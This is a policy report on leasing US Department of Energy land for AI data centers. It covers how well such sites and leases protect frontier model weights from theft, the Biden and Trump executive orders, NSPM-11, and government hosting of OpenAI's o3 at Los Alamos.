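The sites do have some of the infrastructure that data centers need. The department describes Paducah as having transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber-optic connections and available land. At Portsmouth, the existing grid is to supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts. But 800 megawatts is only a tenth of the capacity OpenAI plans to lease, and the rest depends on new power plants and lines.

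RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) examined 17 Department of Energy sites and 12 military sites across the country and found that nearly all of them lacked enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data center. RAND estimated that energy infrastructure at that scale would cost in the same range as building the data center itself. It therefore recommends that agencies rank sites by energy cost and grid access before they invite bids.

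A developer may also need fewer permits on federal land, because a city or county generally cannot zone it. A private tenant there may still have to meet state environmental rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest, although it assumed that federal law ruled out state land-use planning for the mine. At Paducah, the agreement to supply electricity also needs approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission. Any parts of the Portsmouth campus on private land would not be exempt from zoning.

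Leasing federal land can also require an environmental study under federal law, which a data center on private land may not need if no federal agency has a decision to make about it. Trump's order is meant to shorten these studies. Contaminated sites take even more work, since the department must make sure a parcel is fit for use before handing it over.

So far, there is little sign that building on federal land has been faster. In April 2025 the department hoped to have data centers operating by the end of 2027, but the earliest date at any of the sites is now 2028, at Portsmouth, and the first buildings there may stand on private land. Paducah is not due to be complete until 2031 or 2032, although parts of it could open sooner. Without a comparable project on private land, nobody can say how much time the program has saved, if any.

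The main drawback for the public is that the land can't be used for other purposes. The department's spokesman at Oak Ridge mentioned industry, defense and science as alternatives, and 83 of the acres on offer there belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. The government keeps ownership, but a gigawatt-scale data center would be hard to remove. RAND wants formal guidelines on who must dismantle a facility when its use ends.

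Local governments may also give up tax revenue. They can't tax federal land, but they can usually tax a private tenant's buildings or its use of the land. Pike County (2026), where the Portsmouth site lies, has drawn up a term sheet that would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make payments in lieu of taxes of $120 million in early installments and about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. The payments would total $1.5 billion for the assumed 17 buildings, or about $930 million for only ten. Whether the county would gain or lose revenue depends on how much property tax the buildings would otherwise have owed.

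The term sheet also includes $300 million in payments linked to the financing of particular buildings. SB Energy would owe this money only if a new county port authority exempted its construction materials from sales tax. These tax breaks would come from local government and could also go to a data center on private land, so they are not part of the federal subsidy.

### Local opposition

The county commissioners approved the term sheet on 18 November 2026, after negotiators finished it at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The term sheet is not binding, and the county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would change hands until the parties signed a definitive agreement. Six days later, residents filled another meeting and spoke for more than three hours about their land, health and homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*).

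Opponents elsewhere have focused on power and water. Van Brimmer counts 12 data center projects planned along the Savannah River, including the one on federal land. Academic experts estimate that generating electricity for them would consume at least 20 million gallons of water a day, and a local conservation group doubts that the river can supply it. Many new data centers recirculate their cooling water, as OpenAI says the Ohio ones will. Recirculation reduces direct water use but requires more electricity to cool the water again.

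Near Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane counties have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. Pounds notes that the moratoriums do not apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules. The Straits Times reports that a March 2026 Gallup poll found more than 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data center near their homes.

This opposition may be one reason for using federal land. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a press digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says officials wanted to overcome growing local resistance as well as speed up AI development. But developers on federal land still have to deal with local politics. SB Energy, for example, is still negotiating with Pike County over taxes. In a RAND workshop with 14 participants from government and industry, an exercise about a federally approved data center showed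 how community opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure could combine into a security crisis.

U.S. Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan has proposed a bill to ban AI data centers on federal land. The ban would rule out the planned federal leases, but SB Energy could still build on the private parcels near Portsmouth.

### The reasons officials gave

When the department announced the Paducah project, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said federal land would help add power generation, create jobs and "ensure the United States wins the AI race." Tim Walsh, who leads the department's cleanup program, stressed returning the land to productive use and reviving nearby communities. Kentucky congressman Andy Barr mentioned energy security. Nothing in the announcement concerns protecting AI models from theft.

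The NNSA runs the Savannah River competition and guards nuclear weapons materials at other sites, but its administrator, Brandon Williams, did not mention foreign spies or stolen models in the remarks that MeriTalk quotes. He said that the partnership would "strengthen our national security," alongside American leadership in AI and a larger energy supply. At Oak Ridge, a senior official called the effort "Manhattan Project 2.0," referring to producing energy for the AI race. In all these statements, security means having enough computing power and electricity inside the United States.

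Officials did not publicly present the program as a security subsidy, but they could still write security duties into its leases. RAND recommends that agencies develop formal guidelines for these partnerships that specify, among other things, who is responsible for security.

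## What protection comes with a federal lease

A federal lease could protect a frontier developer in two ways. The land might be safer than private land, because the Department of Energy already guards nuclear material and secret research at some of its sites. As landlord, the government could also impose a lease security condition, a security duty that the tenant accepts in return for the site. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a site could have either protection without the other.

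### The guarded perimeter

The department sets different levels of security for different areas of its sites. The public can enter some areas freely, others require a badge, and armed guards are concentrated around the inner areas that hold nuclear material or classified work. A tenant's protection therefore depends on where its parcel is.

The Department of Energy is offering to lease parts of very large properties. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a law firm's summary of the four solicitations, lists 785 acres as available on a 3,555-acre reservation at Paducah. At Savannah River, the department expects to lease 250 to 450 of more than 3,100 developable acres, which are all within a much larger site. The Idaho offer covers 44,000 acres. The summary describes power lines, water and fiber-optic routes, but it does not describe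 any parcel as inside a guarded area.

A leased parcel is more likely to lie outside the site's guarded area than inside it. At Paducah, the leasing law covers property the Department of Energy does not currently need, which would normally exclude an area used for sensitive work. Construction also brings in many workers for a year or more, and the department has little reason to let them through the gates that protect its nuclear material.

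A federal lease would not automatically entitle the tenant to protection by federal guards. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department arm its own and its contractors' guards to protect property under US jurisdiction. That covers government land and buildings, but it is less clear whether it covers a tenant's privately owned servers. Even if guards may protect the servers, they have no evident duty to do so, so a tenant that wanted them to patrol its fence or answer its alarms within five minutes would need a written commitment. State or local police may also have to deal with ordinary crime, since federal ownership of land does not by itself end a state's criminal jurisdiction.

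The published lease terms contain no sign of a federal commitment to protect the site. Perkins Coie describes the leases as "as is, where is," meaning that tenants take the land in its existing condition. Tenants must build, operate and eventually dismantle everything themselves.

IFP notes that the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear power plant in Washington State, stands on part of the Hanford site that the department has leased to Energy Northwest, a group of public utilities. Hanford once made plutonium for nuclear weapons, yet Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require the plant's operator to provide its own physical protection. Its security duties would be much the same on private land.

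IFP argues that data centers are safer in the United States than abroad because American intelligence agencies have more resources and can respond to attacks on assets in the country. This is a reason to build in the United States instead of the Persian Gulf, but it applies equally to federal and private land.

### Four ways to steal from a leased site

A tenant might have a fenced building on leased land, an ordinary internet connection and employees without security clearances. A foreign intelligence service could try to break in over the network, recruit an insider, tamper with hardware before delivery or enter the building.

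A site's fence does not stop intruders who attack over the network. Fast connections are one of the attractions of these sites, and the Savannah River solicitation promotes its long-distance fiber routes. The lease does not make government analysts responsible for monitoring the tenant's network.

Gate security does not stop an insider who has a valid badge. Moving to federal land does not give the tenant's staff security clearances either, because the government grants those to people who need classified information, and training a commercial model does not normally involve any. The tenant would still depend on private background checks and on rules that require two people for sensitive work.

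Tampered hardware can also arrive through the gate on a delivery truck. A guard who searches the truck for weapons will not find altered firmware in a server, so the tenant still has to check its suppliers and inspect its equipment as it would elsewhere.

Federal land can make a site harder to break into or spy on. An outer fence and a long private road give guards more time to notice an intruder. Distance also weakens the electromagnetic signals a spy could pick up from outside, and a government landlord can refuse to lease the neighboring plot to a suspicious company. These benefits are smaller if the public can drive up to the parcel, and they do little against someone who hides a listening device during construction.

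An example with invented figures shows how much a better perimeter might matter. Suppose that over some period a remote attack has a 10 percent chance of success, an insider 8 percent, tampered hardware 4 percent and physical entry 2 percent. If the attacker tries all four and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.98) ≈ 22.1 percent.

If the federal site made physical entry impossible, the chance would fall only to about 20.5 percent. The benefit would be larger if physical entry were the easiest method, which may become true once a developer has blocked the others. An SL5 facility would therefore gain more from a guarded site than the ordinary tenant in this example.

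### What Biden's order would have required

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease sites for frontier AI data centers and to aim for full operation by the end of 2027. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists ten characteristics of a good site, including suitable ground, transmission lines, clean air and fast telecommunications. The only one about national security concerns whether a data center would interfere with some other security interest at the site, and none covers how hard the site would be for a thief to enter.

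The order addressed theft through the choice of tenants and the terms of their leases. Subject to the two departments' judgment, applicants had to submit a plan for "lab-security measures," including rules on who and what could enter. These measures covered physical, cyber and other threats to a data center or the information inside it. Security was one of 16 unranked criteria for choosing the winners, along with financing, energy efficiency, labor standards and others.

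Successful applicants would have taken on these main duties:

| Subject | What the tenant would have owed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards for property at the site, including model weights | NIST still had to identify the standards |
| Evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, on joint research and testing of models for national security and other serious risks | The clause gave the institute no power to block a model |
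| Investors | Report who financed the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk | The departments decided case by case |
| Federal access | Help assess models' effects on national security and give agencies access for national security uses | Agencies would pay, on terms at least as good as market rates |
| Costs | Pay for construction, new clean power, transmission and environmental reviews, plus the market value of the land | In-kind contributions could count toward the cost of the lease |

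The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these as contractual obligations that would hold developers accountable. Tenants would also have had to plan to offer spare computing to small firms, and to buy some advanced US-made chips or work toward using them.

Since tenants had to pay market value for the land, any subsidy would have come mainly from faster permits and access to power. The security clause covered weights that a tenant created, altered, ran or kept at the site, and also any it handled "in the course of work performed on the site." On one reading, a model trained there would have stayed under the security standards even after the developer copied it to another data center. That would have helped protect every copy of the weights, which a guarded site alone cannot do.

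The level of protection was much less certain. The order directed NIST to identify "available standards and guidelines," in consultation with defense, energy and intelligence officials, and to improve on them later. It did not require SL4, SL5 or resistance to any particular attacker. Depending on how strict the chosen standards were, the leases could have been demanding or might have added little to what a careful developer already did.

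The order also left it partly unclear whom the duties would bind. It defined "non-Federal parties" as companies that contract with the two departments, and several duties applied to such parties when they owned or operated a data center. At Portsmouth, the planned federal lease is with SB Energy, which is to rent to OpenAI. Under a similar arrangement, the landlord might have had to sign the evaluation memorandum even though the AI company held the models. The departments could have solved this by requiring the landlord to pass every duty on to its customers, including any customer that later took over the building.

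Giving federal agencies access to models is different from protecting the models. Access through the developer's own service would not create a new target, but if an agency ran its own copy, someone would have to guard that copy too.

### What remained after July 2025

President Trump's EO 14318 revoked all of Biden's order in one sentence, which is reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The revocation came before the Department of Energy announced its four sites, so none of the department's data center tenants took on the duties in the table.

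The revocation removed the presidential instruction to put security terms into every lease, along with the planned standards, evaluation agreements and investor checks. The department kept its power to lease land and negotiate terms, so officials can still ask a tenant to protect model weights.

The later solicitations focus on building and powering the data centers. Perkins Coie reports that the department would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* lists the same three criteria. Biden's order, by contrast, made security an explicit criterion.

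The Idaho solicitation comes closest to mentioning protection. According to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, one of its goals was "secure, scalable" infrastructure that used energy and water efficiently. Their summary includes no security standard that defines "secure". They also report that the department would look favorably on projects that included new nuclear power. Applicants could propose to supply the government with computing or pay part of the rent in kind, but the department expected most of the rent in cash and offered no funding.

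Both law firms were summarizing the solicitations for potential bidders and may have left out security clauses. Perkins Coie mentions that each solicitation sets out lease terms. Still, a duty to protect model weights against a foreign intelligence service would be expensive and unusual, so a lawyer would have good reason to warn bidders about it. The summaries are therefore moderate evidence that the solicitations contain no such duty.

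The department could still add a security duty to the leases, since those for Portsmouth and Paducah were unsigned in late August 2026 and NNSA (2026) had chosen Amentum only for negotiations. The security review at Savannah River may not serve the same purpose, because it may focus more on protecting the nuclear site from the data center than on protecting a tenant's models. Adding a costly duty now would be harder than it would have been before the competition, because the bidders planned their projects without it.

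### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Institute for Progress proposed a more ambitious exchange. In its "Special Compute Zones," the government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and the companies would have to protect their models against the most sophisticated attackers. The zones could include private land, such as the sites of retiring coal plants, so the security duties would be tied to help with power and permits, regardless of who owned the land.

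The argument starts from the claim that developers underinvest in security. IFP adds that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best attackers and need help from intelligence agencies. Money alone would not make up for that lack of expertise.

The next premise is that faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer, and matters much more than cheap electricity. IFP puts the capital cost of a data center using Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, at about $45,000 per chip. Spread over four years, that comes to $11,250 a year, while electricity costs about $550 a year. Leaving the equipment idle for one month wastes about $940 per chip, more than a year's electricity. A company might therefore accept considerable inconvenience to open sooner.

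The government must also be able to deliver that speed. IFP would rely on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industries that matter to national defense. Officials could give data center projects priority for gas turbines and transformers, and lend money for new power plants. The act might even let projects skip some environmental reviews, though IFP acknowledges that projects under the act have gone through such reviews until now. Opponents would probably challenge an exemption in court, and a long lawsuit could cancel out the time the companies had hoped to save.

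If these premises hold, a company will accept the security duties when they cost less than the time saved is worth. In the earlier invented example, a security measure cost $300 million but was worth only $200 million to the developer, so opening sooner would have to be worth at least $100 million to make up the difference. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay, scaled up to a 1-gigawatt data center, is about $5 billion a year, so the government would need to help the company open roughly one week sooner.

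However, security can also cause delays. If shielded construction added three months, the company would lose about another $1.25 billion, and the government would have to save it more than three months for the deal to be worthwhile. The company would also measure that saving against its best private site, and if it could get power there almost as quickly, it would have little reason to accept strict terms.

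The proposal removes the disadvantage of investing in security only if most frontier developers join. Legally requiring every frontier developer to invest in security would avoid this problem, but it would not give companies faster access to power in return.

### Were the security terms too weak?

IFP criticized Biden's order for doing too little to speed up permits and equipment deliveries, and for requiring clean power when IFP expected natural gas to meet much of the near-term demand. It also called the security requirements "not yet sufficient" to protect the most important AI technology from foreign theft. The order's reliance on available standards supports this criticism, because NIST had no finished standard for protecting a frontier model against a leading state.

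The institute's list begins with seven existing standards and guides. They include the highest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, the strictest FedRAMP baseline for government cloud services, and a NIST standard for hardware that encrypts sensitive data. Others cover secure software development and strict limits on who can access data. Several of these standards protect sensitive but unclassified information, a lower category than the classified information kept in a SCIF. IFP concedes that the list is neither complete nor well suited to defending AI data centers against the best attackers. A lease that required only these standards would have much the same weakness as Biden's order.

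The proposal is meant to fill the gap with direct government help, which is its main advantage over a plain lease. Besides staff screening and mock attacks, IFP wants intelligence agencies to track shipments of equipment, protect them in transit and inspect devices before they enter a data center. Agencies would also help design the buildings and networks and prepare a plan for countering foreign spies. NIST would look for gaps in hardware standards, and government laboratories would research ways to protect whole clusters of chips from physical attack.

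These measures address remote intrusion, insiders and tampered hardware, threats against which a federal parcel by itself adds almost no protection. But an agency could provide them just as well at a private site. The government would still need enough specialists to do the work, and it would have to decide which developers to help first.

### What companies asked for

Replies to the department's April 2025 request for information give some indication of what would attract companies to federal land. Park (2025), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, set out the company's "essential considerations" for a site: at least 300 buildable acres, stable ground, plenty of water, good transport links, and a skilled workforce in a supportive community. Protection from theft was not on the list. Security came up only in the part on local labor, where OpenAI said it hoped to find security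 and cybersecurity staff, among other workers, nearby.

The rest of the letter is mainly about speed and money. OpenAI would consider whether a federal site offered faster permits for large power plants and quicker access to equipment or the grid when deciding whether to bid. Park also asked for favorable electricity prices, tax incentives, low-interest loans and purchase guarantees. The interest in speed fits the premise behind Special Compute Zones that faster access to power is a strong incentive.

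The letter is poor evidence of how much OpenAI cares about protecting its models. The department had asked about construction, energy and partnerships, so a reply could easily leave out theft. Companies also have good reasons not to volunteer for costly lease conditions or describe their weaknesses in a letter that may become public. Park mentions that OpenAI sent comments on data center security to another federal agency in 2024. The letter supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI did not present federal protection as a reason to build on federal land.

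*Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the reply from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, presents AI as a contest with China but does not discuss the theft of models either. FDD had no data center of its own to build and no obvious commercial reason to avoid the subject. It favors federal sites because they could relieve pressure on local land and housing markets and make room for new power plants. FDD also wants the national laboratories to share high-quality data and computing with private firms. That could give a foreign spy another reason to target those firms, so such an agreement would need its own security terms.

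Two letters cannot represent everyone who replied, and only one of them comes from a frontier developer. But Park asked for "predictable, easy-to-execute lease agreements," and security duties like those in Biden's order would make a lease harder to negotiate and more expensive to carry out. The department would probably have to offer clear time savings to persuade a company like OpenAI to accept those duties.

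## Government data centers for defense and intelligence work

Federal agencies already run computers in accredited buildings, on isolated networks and with cleared staff, in systems built to guard the government's own secrets. A tenant on Department of Energy land would lack most of this protection. Since 2025 the White House has called for larger systems of this kind to run AI models, and at least one frontier developer's model already runs on a government supercomputer. How much government hosting reduces the risk of theft depends on how many other copies of the model exist and how well their holders guard them.

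### The AI Action Plan and NSPM-11

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order on federal sites. One section calls for high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The centers are meant to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. RAND's SL5 is meant for a similar attacker, though the plan does not mention RAND's levels.

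The section is about protecting the government's data. It predicts that agencies will use AI on raw intelligence and other very sensitive material, so it calls for strong protection wherever the models run. It does not mention training. A data center that met this goal would also protect the weights of any model inside it as a side effect.

Under the plan, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to set technical standards for these data centers, working with industry and federally funded research centers. Agencies are also to make more use of classified computing. Elsewhere in the plan, several agencies are to help private AI developers protect against hackers and insiders, but the plan does not connect that help to the government's own data centers.

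On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence. In section 4(b) he gave his science adviser and his budget director 90 days to write a roadmap for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the roadmap should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses of AI. It does not define those requirements or give the number, size or location of the facilities. The work is subject to appropriations, so Congress would have to fund the facilities before they could be built. Section 4(c) separately covers help for developers' own security.

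### Roadmap, standards and money

The roadmap was due on 3 September 2026, and no public version appears to exist. Officials may have met the deadline, because Trump did not require them to publish the roadmap. A classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same day, and the roadmap could easily be classified too, since it is a plan for protecting intelligence computers.

The technical standards that the Action Plan called for also do not appear to be finished, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST covers only part of the subject. NSPM-11 gave defense and intelligence officials until 3 October to prepare baseline security practices for AI and methods for checking that high-security AI systems meet their requirements. White House officials must review both before publication.

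The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers, chips and highly secure data centers, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). A Pentagon official described it as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure."

*Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, gives a larger total of $46 billion, based on its reading of the budget papers. It counts $29.5 billion for computers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centers with their power, cooling and secure rooms, and $4.2 billion for other equipment, including encryption devices. The two accounts differ on whether the $29.5 billion covers buildings. If the Russian breakdown is correct, the Pentagon would spend about 42 cents on data centers for every dollar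 spent on computers, and only part of those 42 cents would pay for security.

Congress had not approved the request by mid-November, although fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four main House and Senate defense committees had marked up the spending proposal by August. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting markup on 15 November. In the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee recommends about $92 billion above the administration's discretionary request for priorities such as munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding. AI computing is not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

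### The defense authorization acts

Congress also passes a defense authorization act each year, which sets policy and authorizes spending but does not supply the money. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft. These requirements could improve security at the companies that sell AI to the military, but the section does not provide them with a government data center.

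The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. The House bill would create a program for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* also describes a framework for approving AI models more quickly for use on Pentagon systems. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. These provisions would help the military use commercial models, but MeriTalk's summaries mention no plan for the government to host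 a developer's training.

Both bills leave out $350 billion that the administration wanted Congress to approve through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. If any of the AI Arsenal money was part of that $350 billion, Congress would have to provide it in another law.

The House authorization bill would bar companies that lease military land for data centers from using certain circuit boards, chips and other components that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made. In effect, this would make protection against tampered hardware a condition of the lease. The Army warned that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The House defense spending bill would separately require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases, according to Picon's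 *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

### Classified clouds and laboratory machines

Agencies already buy much of their classified computing from commercial cloud companies. Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work in 2014 and another for secret work in 2017, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle offer similar services. These systems have no connection to the public internet. The company usually owns and maintains the machines, but they count as government-hosted computing because the government accredits the facility and decides who may use it.

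The largest announced expansion is also private. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 reports that the Pentagon reached agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. Air-gapped secret and top-secret networks can't share one running model, so each would need its own copy of the model's weights.

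The Department of Energy has its own supercomputers at the national laboratories. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has more than 43,000 AI-capable accelerators and runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Solstice is meant for open scientific research, so its size alone does not mean it will be protected like a classified system.

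Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models on a common research platform. In NSPM-11, he told the Secretary of Energy to also use the mission for national security work, including through partnerships with private companies. A developer might gain computing time or data from a joint project, but the mission is for government research and does not offer companies a protected place to train their commercial models.

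### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The clearest public example of a frontier model on a government machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the NNSA. The laboratory's supercomputer Venado opened in April 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines an AI accelerator with a general-purpose processor. Researchers used it for unclassified work in its first year, on subjects such as new materials, disease and the power grid. The laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) explains that Los Alamos had always planned to move the machine to a secure network afterwards.

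On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's latest "o-series" reasoning models on Venado. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft would help with the installation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, an o-series model. Researchers were to use the machine to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other subjects.

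The laboratory physically holds a copy of the weights. Its August announcement describes the models as running on Venado's own chips, which must load the weights to run them. Neither announcement explains who legally owns the copy, who keeps any encryption keys, or whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights. OpenAI could in principle have supplied the weights in encrypted form and allowed only approved chips to decrypt them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

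Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share Venado, which is on a classified network. Los Alamos has not published the network's name or classification level.

Up to 15,000 scientists connected with the national laboratories could have access to the model, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Albuquerque Journal. The number may be lower now that Venado is on a classified network, because its users need security clearances. Asking the model questions does not let a scientist copy it. System administrators are a greater concern because they may have access to the stored files, but their number is not public.

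OpenAI had already released o3 to its customers in April 2025. The copy at Los Alamos let government researchers use the model with classified information. It did not replace the copies in the data centers that served OpenAI's customers or change how OpenAI protected the computers where it trained new models.

### A mission copy and a training cluster

A government copy for missions and a developer's training cluster both contain model weights, but people use them for different purposes.

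| | Government copy for missions | Developer's training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Answering questions and analyzing government data | Creating and improving models |
| Weights present | One or more finished versions | Many saved versions, some unfinished and unreleased |
| Other secrets | Classified questions, data and results | Research code, training data and methods |
| Usual users | Cleared government staff and contractors | The developer's researchers, many without clearances |
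| Computing needed | Enough to run the model for its users | Enough to train the next model |

Venado has far more superchips than it would need to hold one large AI model. If each superchip can hold about 100 gigabytes of weights in fast memory, ten could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, although running it would take some extra memory. The other 2,550 could serve more users or do other work.

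Training takes far longer on the same machine. If a training run needs *C* calculations, and each of *N* chips completes *s* useful calculations per second, the run takes *C*/(*N* × *s*) seconds. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, Venado would need about 98 million seconds, or just over three years, for an illustrative run of 10²⁶ calculations, even if it did nothing else. The largest frontier runs probably need more calculations than this.

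A training cluster is also harder to isolate than a machine that only runs a finished model. Staff can install a finished model on an air-gapped machine and leave it unchanged for months, but training requires a steady supply of new data and code. Operators regularly save the weights during training so they can resume after a failure, and each saved version is another file that could be stolen. An unreleased model may be more valuable to a foreign state than one that anyone can use through the developer's service.

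### The least protected copy

Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model in its training cluster and another in the data center that serves its customers, then gives the government a third copy. To use invented figures, a capable attacker would have a 10 percent chance of stealing the training cluster's copy, a 25 percent chance of stealing the customer data center's copy, and a 2 percent chance of stealing the government's copy.

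An attacker that could try only one of them would choose the customer data center and have a 25 percent chance of success. Perfect protection for the government's copy would not change that. If the attacker tried all three and the attempts were independent, its chance of getting the model would be

1 − (0.90 × 0.75 × 0.98) ≈ 33.9 percent.

If the government's copy were impossible to steal, the chance of theft would be 32.5 percent, the same as before the government received a copy. Better protection for a new copy can keep it from adding to the risk, but it cannot make the existing copies safer. Halving the risk at the customer data center would reduce the total to about 22.8 percent.

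An attacker's chance of stealing a model's weights is at least as high as its chance of stealing the least protected copy, however well the others are protected. This holds even if attempts on different copies aren't independent. In practice they may not be, because one flaw in a widely used chip, or one corrupt engineer who prepares weights for delivery, could expose several copies at once.

More government users could mean more copies of a model. In NSPM-11, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to set up exchanges of data and models across several secure networks. If agencies held ten copies of a model and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be about 9.6 percent. Officials could limit this risk by running one shared copy on each network instead of giving every agency its own.

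Some copies of a model are more valuable than others, which the argument does not account for. The government might have a version that answers questions the public version refuses, or one it has trained further on classified data. Stealing that version could do more damage than stealing the commercial model, so strong protection would be worthwhile even if the developer's copies remained vulnerable. But an outdated government copy may be worth little to a thief.

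A government data center would reduce the risk to the developer's main model only if the developer moved the model there and either deleted the other copies or protected them equally well. This would be difficult for a model with millions of customers, but easier for one that was still in training or that the developer had decided was too dangerous to release.

### What hosting frontier training would take

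The government could start by hosting models only to answer questions, as in RAND's SL5 design and the Action Plan. Training models would need a larger facility with different rules.

Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. El Capitan has enough accelerators for a run of roughly that size, but the NNSA would have to interrupt its nuclear weapons work for months. A run ten times as large would need about 290,000 chips, which would draw about 435 megawatts at an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts exceeds that, but the company intends to divide it among regions with different classification levels. The government would probably need most of the computing in one place, since the draft SL5 standard makes training across several sites very difficult.

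Frontier developers replace their chips often, so a government machine can quickly fall behind. Venado opened with Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, and Nvidia has since introduced two more generations, Blackwell and Rubin. At IFP's older estimate of $45,000 in capital costs per chip, including each chip's share of the data center, 290,000 chips would cost about $13 billion. Replacing everything every four years would cost about $3.3 billion a year. The actual figure could be lower because the building would outlast the chips, or higher because newer chips cost more.

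The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request would cover the initial purchase, but Congress would have to keep paying for replacements, which its budget process makes uncertain. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly extends the previous year's funding and generally prevents new projects. A developer that relied on government machines could be delayed by a year as a result. To avoid this, the government could own and guard the building while the developer or a cloud company owned the chips and replaced them on its own schedule.

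If a developer trained its models on a classified network, its researchers would need security clearances, which often take months and which foreign citizens generally can't get. The developer would have to exclude many of its researchers or have them work through cleared colleagues. Officials might also have to review results before they left the network. A model trained on classified data could become classified, which would prevent the developer from selling it to the public.

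The government could avoid much of this with a separate facility that had SL5 protection but no classified information. Staff would still undergo strict vetting, but the rules could be designed to protect a company's model instead of state secrets. The two uses are hard to combine on one machine. At Los Alamos, Venado became unavailable for open research once it moved to the classified network, and the laboratory planned another AI machine for basic science.

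A developer would need a guarantee that it could finish a training run, because the military might want the chips in a crisis and even a short interruption would be expensive. The Action Plan already proposes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, so the government is unlikely to give up priority on its own machines without a clear contract.

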